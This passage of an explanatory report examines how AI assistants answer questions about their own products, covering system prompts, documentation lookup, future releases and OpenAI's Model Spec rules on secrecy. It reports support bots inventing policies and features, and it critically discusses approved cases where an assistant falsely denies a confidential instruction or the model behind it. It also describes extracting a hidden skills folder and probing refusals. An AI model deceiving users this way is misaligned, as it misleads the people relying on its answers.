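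A bigger conflict is between the product section and the instruction to admit ignorance. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to say it doesn't know when asked about prices, message limits, steps within the app or "anything related to Claude or Anthropic". Read literally, that last phrase would cover the whole product section, so a model that had just read about Claude's voice mode would have to say it didn't know whether Claude had a voice mode.

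Anthropic almost certainly doesn't mean that, since it introduces the section as information to use "in case the person asks". The sensible reading is that Claude should share the listed information and decline to answer anything else. The September wording is closer to this reading because it refers to "other product questions" after naming limits, costs and actions in the app. Claude still has to interpret the instruction each time, so two users may get different answers to the same question. Anthropic could remove the conflict by adding "that this section does not answer".

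The order also makes "I don't know" ambiguous, because a model trained on web text up to May 2026 has probably seen the prices of Claude subscriptions many times. Strictly speaking, "I may have an outdated figure" would be more honest. The instruction is still good for the user, because it replaces a price that could be wrong with the address of a support page that Anthropic maintains, though checking it takes an extra click.

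### The parts Anthropic does not publish

Users can only partly check Claude's statements about its instructions against the published prompt, because Anthropic keeps other versions private, including those for chats with web search. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also does not publish the prompts for Claude Cowork or Claude Code.

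The day after Fable 5.1 came out, Willison found an example of the difference. Claude has a tool called end_conversation that permanently closes a chat. In its June prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic allowed the model to use the tool after a single warning if a user mistreated the model. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 does not mention the tool, so Willison asked the model about it.

Fable 5.1 said it would end a chat if the user asked it to and confirmed that they understood the step was permanent. It would also end one as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. It attributed these rules to "a different layer" of its instructions. It said that the core prompt is followed by blocks of text for particular features, such as memory, past chats, web search and file creation. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial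 portions of the prompt unpublished.

There is good evidence that unpublished instructions exist. Anthropic acknowledges unpublished versions, and a model normally receives descriptions of its tools in a system prompt. Breunig also compared the published Fable 5.1 prompt with an unofficial copy, which contains rules on web search and on storing sensitive personal details that the published version lacks. Anthropic has not confirmed that copy, so it is weaker evidence than the company's own statement.

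The test cannot confirm that the unpublished text contains the rules Claude described, because the model could have learned them elsewhere. Anthropic announced the feature in August 2025, well before Fable 5.1's cutoff, and gave much the same two occasions for using it. The model might have remembered these facts and attributed them to hidden instructions, a plausible guess since the tool was available to it. However, its answer differs from the June prompt, which required a single warning and did not mention earlier attempts to redirect the user. That difference makes hidden instructions somewhat more likely, but one conversation is not enough to confirm them.

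A model should be able to report text from its own input well, since it only has to copy or summarize it. But users cannot see the text, so they cannot tell an accurate summary from an invented one. Willison was cautious even about the published part of Claude's prompts. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to summarize changes in them, partly because it was cheap but mainly because he worried that Claude's instructions might influence its opinions of them.

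### What other companies publish

xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, three months after the prompt had included an order never to display it. The company did so after an unauthorized change to the prompt had made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication lets outsiders look for changes like that one, provided the published text matches what the assistant actually receives.

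OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and which instructions should take priority when they conflict. Google publishes policy guidelines for its Gemini app, which describe the kinds of output the app should avoid. Both documents help a reader judge whether an answer broke the company's rules. Neither lists current models and features, as Anthropic's instructions to Claude do, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a statement by ChatGPT or Gemini about its own product came from its instructions, came from its training or was made up.

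## Answers looked up in the product's documentation

Anthropic leaves prices, message limits and instructions for use out of Claude's system prompt. Companies keep such details in help pages and developer documentation, which they can correct at any time. An assistant that finds the right page can answer correctly about a feature that launched yesterday, without any change to its training or prompt. But a lookup takes several steps, and the answer can go wrong at any of them.

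### From the question to the page

When a user of Claude Code asks what the command "/agents" does, the model first has to recognize that the question is about a product whose details change. If it doesn't, it answers from memory, and the reply may read just like one based on a lookup. The need for a lookup is hardest to recognize when the product fact is a small part of a larger request. For example, if a user asks for a program that uses Claude, the program will contain a model identifier, and the model may fill in an old one.

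The model then has to work out which product the user means. "What are the limits?" has one answer for the chat app and another for the API. The answer can also depend on the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, a built-in helper named Explore normally runs on the same model as the main conversation. If that model is Fable, Explore switches to Opus for people with a Claude subscription but stays on Fable for people who connect through Amazon Bedrock. An assistant that can't tell how the user connects should ask or give both answers.

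Next, the model has to find the page. Some search software ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and gives rare words more weight. Other software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Claude Code's documentation also has an index of all its pages, which a model can use as a table of contents.

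A chatbot can find the right documentation page and still mislead users if it reads only part of the page. In current versions of Claude Code, "/agents" prints a reminder to ask Claude for changes or edit the files directly, but in version 2.1.197 and earlier, it opens an interactive wizard with two tabs. Both facts are in the same note, and a chatbot that uses only the first will confuse anyone who hasn't updated.

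Finally, the model writes the answer and, ideally, links to the page. It can still add something from memory that the page doesn't support, such as a menu that other apps have. A link makes the answer easier to check but doesn't prove that the page supports it.

### Anthropic's instructions for looking up its own products

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions and files that Claude opens when they are relevant to a task. *Introducing Claude Skills* mentions skills for producing spreadsheets, presentations and PDF forms. Claude first sees only a short description of each skill and reads the rest if the description fits the task, so whether Claude uses a skill depends largely on how its description is worded.

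A skill called product-self-knowledge covers facts about Anthropic's own products. Its text seems to be public only in third-party copies, with no official page to confirm the wording. OpenSkillIndex's *product-self-knowledge* reproduces a description that tells Claude to check the documentation instead of relying on memory, because "your training data may be outdated or wrong", and Tessl's *product self knowledge* has the same sentence. The match suggests a common source but doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote it. Such copies are easy to make, though, as Willison showed when he asked Claude to zip its built-in skills folder, then downloaded the file and published its contents.

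The instructions follow much the same steps as the "/agents" example. Claude is to identify the product, go to its documentation, check the details on a specific page, and answer with the product's name and a link. If Claude is still uncertain, it is to send the user to the documentation.

Copies of the *product-self-knowledge* skill differ on when Claude should check the documentation. Under the description in Playbooks' copy, Claude should use the skill when users ask about features, installation, prices or limits. The OpenSkillIndex version applies whenever the reply would include specific facts about Anthropic's products, even if the user only wanted some code or a comparison of AI companies. Only this broader wording clearly covers someone who asks for a program, but it also means more lookups and slower answers.

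Instructions for finding current information can go out of date too. The copies cover the Claude.ai app, Claude Code and the API, but not Claude Cowork or Claude Design. Their addresses for the Claude Code pages also differ from the one Anthropic now uses. A redirect may fix this, but if a link is dead, Claude has to search for the page or rely on memory. And no skill of this kind can help in a chat where Claude can't open web pages, which is the situation Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 describes.

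Claude Code has a similar arrangement, which Anthropic officially documents. When a user asks about Claude Code's features, the main model can pass the question to claude-code-guide, a subagent that runs on Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model. A subagent is a separate run of a model with its own instructions. It returns only a summary, which keeps long documentation pages out of the main conversation. But the main model then works from that summary, so if Haiku left out the sentence about older versions, the main model would have no sign that anything was missing.

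The guide is also not always available. Claude Code includes its built-in helpers by default in interactive sessions, but developers who run it inside their own programs can remove them. Claude Code may then look up the answer to a question in one setting and answer the same question from its training in another.

### How well lookups work in tests

Software documentation is a good test of retrieval because many versions of the same page exist side by side. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 869 questions about 882 versions of documents from open-source projects. In one example, a component of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1. If someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the correct answer is that the setting doesn't exist. Ordinary retrieval ranked the page for 2.0 last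 of seven, because the pages for later versions discuss the setting and so resemble the question more closely. A model that relies on those pages will answer that the default is "True".

This happens because an embedding mostly captures what a passage is about, and a version number hardly changes that. Nearly identical pages get nearly identical scores, so which version the model receives is partly luck.

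Stuhlmann and colleagues built their own system, which first works out which version a question is about and then searches only the passages from that version. They tested it with four fairly small or mid-sized models. It did best with GPT-5.4 mini, answering 94.4% of questions correctly. Ordinary retrieval scored 27 to 54 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Most of the gain came from sorting the passages by version, which alone added 21 to 47 points. A simple version label on each passage worked about as well as an elaborate graph of how the documents relate (85.5% against 86.1%, a difference that could easily be chance). Companies could do the same with their own help pages at little cost.

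Some questions can't be answered from any single page. If every version of a manual after a certain point describes a feature but none says when it was added, a search for "When was this added?" returns many relevant pages and no date. The system has to compare each version with the one before it. Stuhlmann and colleagues made these comparisons in advance and stored the differences as searchable facts, which raised accuracy on such questions by another 21 to 36 points.

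These figures don't carry over directly to questions about ChatGPT or Claude. The questions behind them were split roughly equally among six categories, most of which depend on the product version, so they were harder in this respect than what users normally ask. Help pages for consumer apps usually exist in one current version, but a general web search also turns up old reviews and copied price lists, with no version label to filter by.

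A customer support assistant must apply rules as well as find them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose policies and procedures fill about 700 interlinked documents. An AI agent talks to a simulated customer, searches the documents and uses software tools to change the customer's account. Agents struggled both to find the right documents and to reason correctly about complicated policies.

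*Learning on the Job* (2026) used the same test, which has 97 tasks, and describes the scoring. A task counts as solved if the bank's records end up exactly as they should. The main measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent solves it in all of k separate attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would score 80% for one attempt but only 41% for four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is harsh if the agent serves one customer once, but it makes sense for a bank, which has to treat all its customers by the same rules.

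The bank test differs from questions about a real product in two ways. The bank is invented, so models can't have learned outdated rules for it in training. A model asked about ChatGPT may answer with last year's plans without searching. The test also scores only the records, so an agent could give the customer false information and still pass if it made the right changes.

*Before the Ticket* (2026), a study of a support assistant for users of a computing centre, grades the answers themselves. It puts 400 questions to five systems and has two AI models score each answer against the recorded solution. The models take off points for invented commands and web addresses, and for claims that staff have done something. These criteria are closer to what a customer needs, but a grader with one recorded solution can mark down a different answer that would also have worked.

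### Support bots that invented features and policies

Companies also use assistants to answer customers first. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a virtual assistant answers support chats first, and a human may join if it can't solve the problem. The system behind it, which OpenAI (2025) described on 29 September 2025, draws on documents, policies and past conversations, uses other models to check replies for correctness, and can look up incidents or handle refunds. Jay Patel, an engineer on the project, said that "we know when the model shouldn't answer".

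The following month, the journalist Tiernan Ray tried it. The ChatGPT app on his iPad froze whenever he enlarged its window. Ray reported for ZDNET that the support bot suggested restarting and reinstalling the app, which didn't help, and then told him to report the bug from a menu inside the app. That menu didn't exist, and the app only had an option for reporting objectionable content in a chat. When Ray pointed this out, the bot agreed, but OpenAI's automated email support then gave him the same false advice and apologized in the same way. A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had no dedicated place for ChatGPT users to report bugs.

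The bot probably described such a menu because many apps have one. Its apology doesn't show that it had checked anything, since Ray had just given it the correct information. When he tried again later, the bot began by explaining that the app had no way to report bugs. OpenAI may have corrected only that fact, so we can't infer from the improvement how the bot would answer questions about other features the app lacks.

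A bot can also stick to its documentation and still fail to help. Vladimir Iglovikov, who maintains an open-source software project, had an email from OpenAI approving six months of free ChatGPT Pro, but a bug prevented him from activating it. In *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, Iglovikov (2026) complains that the support agent kept restating the programme's documentation when he was asking about his own account. This is one customer's account, but the mistake is familiar. A bot can use a general page to explain who qualifies for an offer, but it needs the company's records to tell whether a particular account has received it.

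The best-known case of an invented policy involved Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that people who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and there was no such policy. The story spread among programmers, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

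Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologized on Reddit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes his statement that users were free to use Cursor on several machines and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. Anysphere also began labeling AI-written support replies.

Sam's answer was harder to catch than the one Ray got. Ray could look for the menu and see that it wasn't there, but Cursor's users had no similar check, because the policy fitted what they were seeing and customers normally learn about policies from support emails. The human name also made the answer more convincing. Bots that draft replies for staff are safer in this respect, because someone who knows the product can stop a bad answer. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a case study with 132 real support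 cases, was designed for that arrangement and warns that a fully automatic version would need further safeguards.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on who pays when a customer relies on such an answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

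In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

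Rivers also rejected the argument about the link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Nobody has established that the chatbot hallucinated, though writers on AI often cite the case as an example of hallucination. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have displayed an incorrect reply that an employee had written. How the chatbot worked makes no difference to the ruling, which depends on whether the company took reasonable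 care.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings other courts don't have to follow. Air Canada also referred to terms in its contract without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer, so the reasoning fits a company whose assistant misstates the company's own prices or policies much better than it fits an assistant's false claim about somebody else's product.

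### The feature that ChatGPT invented for Soundslice

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that people can play back and edit. In 2025 Adrian Holovaty, who runs the site, noticed strange uploads in its error logs. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) explains that they were screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar music in ASCII tablature, a simple notation made of typed characters. Soundslice had never supported this notation, and Holovaty was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it.

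New users kept arriving with a false idea of what the site could do. Holovaty considered posting a notice telling people to ignore ChatGPT, but Soundslice built the importer instead. He was glad to add something useful but uneasy about developing features "in response to misinformation". Willison thought building the importer was easier than getting OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

Air Canada could have corrected its own chatbot, but Soundslice had no control over ChatGPT. Soundslice's help pages could have prevented the mistake only if ChatGPT had retrieved them.

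ChatGPT's claim was false when the first users acted on it and became true when Soundslice released the importer. The claim helped bring this about because it sent people to the site, their failed uploads showed up in the logs, and the company responded to what looked like demand. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* called this "gaslight driven development". Some programmers do something similar on purpose. In an online discussion of Holovaty's post, a commenter called kragen describes asking GPT-4 to guess how a piece of software works, then changing the software to match if the guess is better than the real design.

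The new feature doesn't make ChatGPT's earlier answers any more reliable. A fact-checker would have marked the claim wrong in June 2025 and correct once the feature was released, though ChatGPT had no better grounds for it. A test of product answers therefore has to compare each one with the product as it was on the day of the answer. Later models may well get this question right simply because the importer now exists and people have written about it.

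## Questions about future products and unreleased features

Nobody can check an assistant's answer about an unreleased product against the product itself. The assistant may be reporting the company's existing plan or forecasting what the company will do. If the plan changes, an accurate report of it can turn out to be a wrong forecast. Until 10 August 2026, an assistant that said the price of Claude Sonnet 5 would rise on 1 September was reporting Anthropic's plan correctly, but the statement was wrong as a forecast because Anthropic then cancelled the increase.

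### Where an assistant could find an answer

A model's training text includes announcements and rumours about products that were unreleased at the time. By the time the model reaches users, its developer may have released some of these products, postponed others and dropped the rest. The training text doesn't cover these later changes, so the model may describe a product already on sale as a plan, or a dropped one as on its way.

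A model can also guess at future releases by extending a pattern. After GPT-5, OpenAI released a series of models numbered up to GPT-5.6 Sol, which began to reach users on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A model extending that pattern might have guessed that GPT-5.7 would come next, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Such guesses read just like reports of actual plans, and some will be right.

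The system prompt rarely helps a chatbot answer these questions, because companies write it to describe what people can use now. If Opus 5 follows its instructions and says it doesn't know about next year's models, that is usually true.

Search is the most useful source because it can find what the company has made public. OpenAI announces many retirements in advance, as these examples from 2026 show.

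| Announced | Plan for ChatGPT | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini | 13 February | 15 days |
| 18 March | Remove GPT-5 Thinking mini as a choice | 17 April | 30 days |
| 28 May | Retire GPT-4.5 | 27 June | 30 days |
| 28 May | Retire o3 | 26 August | 90 days |

OpenAI carried out the February retirement on the announced day. New models, however, usually appear in the release notes only on the day their rollout begins. Retirements probably get more notice because customers need time to move off an old model, while announcing a launch date early mostly helps competitors. An assistant with search can therefore often tell users how long a model will remain available, but seldom when the next one will arrive.

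A chatbot that looks up an announcement can still misread it. The notice retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 applied only to ChatGPT, not the API. A chatbot that overlooked this might wrongly tell a developer using o3 through the API that they had to find a replacement.

Old pages also continue to describe past releases as upcoming. In an undated entry among those from the summer of 2025, OpenAI writes that GPT-5 is "slowly rolling out" and will reach its Enterprise and Edu plans "soon". OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. An assistant that retrieved only this entry could describe the retired model as upcoming.

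Even an assistant with its developer's complete roadmap could not predict unplanned changes. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two of its settings and accidentally reduced it at the Extended setting too. The company corrected the mistake on 4 February. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content.

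### Why an assistant seldom has inside information

ChatGPT has only its training and its input to draw on, unlike an OpenAI employee, who attends meetings and reads internal messages and might let something slip. A company has good reason to keep secret plans out of a model's training and input, because users may get the assistant to hand them over, as Willison got Claude to hand over its skills folder. A plan made after the model was trained can reach it only as input.

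One exception is when a company describes an unreleased product in the system prompt. In the prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic names Claude Mythos Preview and explains that a small number of trusted organizations use it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude can therefore discuss a model that the public can't use, although Anthropic has already made this information public. Anthropic doesn't promise to release the model, though a user might infer a promise from the phrase "not currently available to the public".

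If a company connects an assistant to its internal files, an employee who asks about the roadmap may also get true, private information about the company's products. The 27 October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists content from files and connectors, which link an assistant to other services, among the things that may be private. The answer could still be wrong, because the document it draws on might be a draft that the company abandoned months ago.

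The Model Spec is a less obvious exception, because this public document mixes plans with facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims for the Spec to describe its models' behaviour "around 0-3 months ahead of the present". In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI also warned that some definitions might cover options still under development, and mentioned a developer setting that it was still building. A careful reader can therefore learn a little about what is coming, but an assistant that looks up the Spec to explain how ChatGPT works today may describe something that ChatGPT doesn't do yet.

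### "In the coming months"

The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 contains one sentence about future models, at the end of a quotation from an Anthropic blog post about the safety filters that redirect some messages from Fable to Opus 5. Anthropic writes that "with more capable models arriving in the coming months", it is trying to make the filters catch fewer harmless messages. Claude may use the quotation to explain the redirection to a confused user.

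If Claude repeats this sentence to someone who asks what is coming next, that person learns only that Anthropic expects to release better models, with no names, features, prices or dates. The quotation is also undated, so Claude can't work out when "the coming months" began. The post describes the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. By 9 November, Anthropic had released two successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A user who heard the sentence that day might have decided to wait for a model that was already available.

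The quotation also names Opus 5 as the model that receives the redirected messages. Opus 5 came out more than six weeks after Fable 5, so this wording can't date from the original launch. Anthropic presumably updated the model's name and left the phrase about the coming months unchanged.

Anthropic's release history would help this user more. The company launched eight generally available models from 9 June to 9 November 2026, on average one every 22 days, and the longest gap was 39 days. Anyone in that period who predicted another Claude model within six weeks would have been right every time. The record is much less useful to someone waiting for a particular model, since users of Haiku, the smallest model, waited almost a year for the successor to Haiku 4.5.

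### OpenAI's example of a good answer

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes an example of how an assistant should talk about a policy that may change. A user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica. In the approved answer, the assistant searches for context, then explains that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit sexually explicit content. It quotes a statement from the May 2024 Spec that the company was exploring whether it could allow such content responsibly, adds that the approach may change over time, and offers to help with characters or plot.

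OpenAI marks three other answers as wrong. In one, the assistant refuses without explanation. In another, it defends the ban with general arguments about misuse, as if the question were settled. In the third, the user talks it into writing the story.

The approved answer distinguishes the current rule from the possible change and cites a dated document that the user can open. If the assistant had answered from memory, it might have given the same 2024 statement without knowing whether the policy had since changed.

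But the approved answer is out of date, as a comment elsewhere in the same document shows. In May 2024, OpenAI was exploring "whether we can responsibly provide" explicit material. In the comment, which appears in the October 2025 edition, the company writes that it is exploring "how to let developers and users generate" erotica in age-appropriate contexts. A search that stops at the first relevant statement can easily miss such a change.

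The 2024 statement was not a reliable sign that the change was near, since the ban was still in the Spec seventeen months later. The assistant's prediction that the approach may change has no deadline, so it can hardly turn out to be wrong. It is useful mainly because it stops the user from assuming that the ban is permanent.

For questions where the assistant has to guess, OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also lists predictions about the future among the things an assistant should be uncertain about. An assistant that has found no announcement has little chance of guessing the right launch date, so by this ranking it should usually not give one.

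### When the assistant knows a secret

So far the problem has been that the chatbot lacks information. If a company or developer puts a secret in the input, two conflicting rules in the October 2025 Spec apply.

The first, "Do not lie", covers false statements, which OpenAI calls lies of commission, and withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding, which it calls lies of omission. The assistant should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially about anything a reasonable user would find surprising or important. But OpenAI, a developer or the user can override this default with an explicit instruction.

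The second rule, "Do not reveal privileged information", has the highest level of authority, so no developer or user can override it. It protects system prompts, unpublished policies, the model's hidden reasoning and other people's private content. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't show it to customers or mention that it exists. An assistant can usually share its identity, capabilities, model family, knowledge cutoff and tools, but not the text that describes them.

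OpenAI illustrates the difference with an instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the assistant should refuse to answer. If the user asks whether it is allowed to use the word, it should admit that it isn't, unless the instruction has been marked as confidential. In another example, if a developer wants all distances in metric units and a user asks for miles, the assistant should say that it can't use miles before giving kilometres, because silently switching units would mislead the user.

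When the rules conflict, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes. The table applies this ranking to an invented case in which a company has told its assistant, in strict confidence, that video calls will launch on 14 April, and a user asks whether video calls are coming.

| Rank | Outcome | What the assistant might reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A good answer | Impossible here, because a full answer would reveal the plan |
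| 2 | A refusal | "I can't discuss unreleased features." |
| 3 | A lie of omission | "I haven't seen an announcement about video calls." |
| 4 | A lie of commission | "No, there are no plans for video calls." |
| 5 | Revealing the secret | "Yes, they launch on 14 April." |

Refusing to answer is better than lying, so the assistant should normally refuse. But a refusal protects a secret only if the assistant would also refuse when it had nothing to hide. Suppose it denies wrong guesses about a launch date and refuses to comment on right ones. A user who asks whether the launch falls in the first half of the year can then rule out half the dates from either reply. Nine questions that each halve the remaining dates are enough to find any day of the year, because they can distinguish 512 possibilities.

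OpenAI permits an assistant to lie to stop this kind of probing. In its example, a user asks about a strictly confidential instruction, and the assistant refuses to answer. When the user quotes the start of the instruction and asks if it looks familiar, the assistant replies vaguely that it could come from a guideline. When the user demands a yes or no, the assistant falsely says no. OpenAI approves all three replies and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

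It states the exception inconsistently. Under "Do not lie", the assistant may never lie to protect an instruction that is only implicitly confidential, but "Do not reveal privileged information" also allows it to lie if the user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick it. If someone kept probing for a launch plan that wasn't marked confidential, the assistant might therefore refuse under the first rule and lie under the second.

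In another case in the Spec, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. The developer tells Fred to deflect questions about this or say it doesn't know. When a user asks directly whether GPT-4 powers the bot, Fred gives the approved reply that it isn't sure. OpenAI describes this as a developer instructing the assistant to lie. It adds that developers who use a model's output to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. This makes the developer responsible for the deception but still allows the model to carry it out.

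Fred's secret is about the present, but the same rules would cover an unreleased product. If an assistant can't answer without breaching confidentiality, OpenAI wants it to reply "as if it did not know the information in the first place". This makes every "I don't know" about future plans less trustworthy. The reply will usually be true, because assistants seldom have such information, but a user can't tell when an assistant is withholding it.

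### Changes to the Model Spec since October 2025

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18. On 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified what an assistant should do about false or unsupported premises. That clarification matters for product questions, which often contain such a premise. For example, a user who asks when video calls will launch assumes they will.

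OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a larger revision built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is faithfulness to human intent. The two values conflict in Fred's case because the developer intends to keep users from learning the truth.

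In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". An explicit instruction can still override principles at the level where OpenAI had placed "Do not lie". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. But Mowshowitz singles out "Do not lie", among other parts, for discussion, so it is safest to treat Fred and the ranking of outcomes as the rules of October 2025.

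### What Anthropic tells Claude not to deny

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic gives Claude more specific instructions, several of which let it withhold information without denying it.

The notice about the June suspension is one of these, and the rules on politics work the same way. Anthropic writes that on contested topics, Claude "needn't deny having opinions, but can decline to share them". The equivalent for an unreleased product would be to say "I can't discuss that" without ever denying that the product exists.

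Users whose messages are redirected, like users of Fred, may not realize which model they are talking to. Anthropic gives Opus 5 text it can use to explain the switch. It also lists the automatic reminders it may add to a user's messages, though it could have kept them secret. OpenAI lets Fred's developer conceal the model.

The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, since Fred belongs to an outside developer, while Anthropic's prompt applies to its own apps. OpenAI sets itself a stricter standard in ChatGPT, where it promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. Users therefore have more reason to trust ChatGPT's answers about an OpenAI model than answers from another company's app, where the developer may have given the model a different name and information to keep secret.

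### Arguments over permitted lies

OpenAI's strongest argument for secrecy is that a policy may contain dangerous information. A detailed policy against helping people make a weapon may have to describe the weapon, so revealing the policy would reveal part of the method. If users could extract the text by watching for refusals, a false denial might be the only protection left. Few people would object to a lie then, but the argument doesn't cover launch dates or the name of the model behind a customer service bot.

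Concealment for commercial reasons needs a different defence. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that users notice, but it is a poor check on concealment, because Fred's users can't switch to a more honest product over something they never find out about.

OpenAI also appeals to how a "high-integrity employee" would protect confidential information. But an honest employee asked about an unreleased product can say "I can't comment on that". Many people would think less of an employee who denied the product existed and then announced it the following week.

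Some of the best material for arguing against these lies comes from OpenAI, whose Model Spec calls truthfulness an anchor for trust and predictability. OpenAI argues that only explicit instructions should override it, because this keeps any change "transparent and legible". The change is transparent to a user who asks for invented statistics for a satirical article, one of the Spec's other examples. But when a developer tells a bot to deceive its users, the instruction is explicit only to the developer.

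Lying also doesn't protect a product plan any better than consistently refusing to answer. Suppose 100 users each ask about a different rumoured feature, and the company is secretly working on 10 of them. If the assistant says "there are no such plans" every time, users who know it may be lying learn nothing, and those who trust it are misled in 10 cases. If it refuses to answer every time, users learn nothing, but none are misled. The assistant could help the 90 users asking about false rumours by denying only those, but then each refusal would reveal a real plan.

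Consistent refusal also deprives some of those 90 users of a true denial that would have helped them. This drawback is small for product plans, because the assistant seldom knows enough to deny a rumour reliably.

### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule shows what a company wants from its models, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI writes that its Model Spec is partly a target, and gives several reasons why models fall short of it. Training may lag behind a new edition or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in other situations.

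In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The company reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, though a small part of the difference comes from judging old models by new rules. A few examples per statement can show whether a model has learned a rule in general, but they show much less about how it behaves when a developer has written a long prompt to hide one particular fact.

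The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues comes closer to that situation, because its tests reward a falsehood. There is little reason to expect a more capable model to resist, because MASK links more computing power to less honesty and Mythos 5.1 readily asserts falsehoods when instructed to. A model told to deny an upcoming product might therefore often do so, though neither result measures how often.

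### How to judge an apparent leak

A single correct launch date is weak evidence that an assistant had inside information. Suppose 1,000 people ask when the next model will come out, and the assistant gives each of them a random day in the next 90. If the launch happens within those 90 days, about 11 people will have the correct date, and those are the screenshots people will share as proof.

A general prediction is even weaker evidence that an assistant has inside information. Anthropic launches models so often that anyone could predict a new Claude model next month. If journalists have already reported a rumour, the assistant may have found it by searching or learned it in training.

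Better evidence of a leak would be a specific detail that the assistant gave before anyone published it, such as an unusual product name or an exact price. A sceptic could also ask the same question in several new conversations with search turned off. Invented dates will usually vary between attempts, while a date written in the system prompt should come back each time. Consistent answers alone don't prove a leak, because a model can also consistently repeat an old rumour from its training.

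## Which model is answering

A chatbot has no direct way to determine which model it is, even though this question looks easier than one about unreleased products because the company already knows the answer.

### Where a model gets its name

A model's name is a label that the company attaches to the model's files. The calculation that produces each word doesn't use this label, so renaming the files wouldn't change the model's answers. The model can state its name reliably only if the company has taught it the name in post-training or put it in the input.

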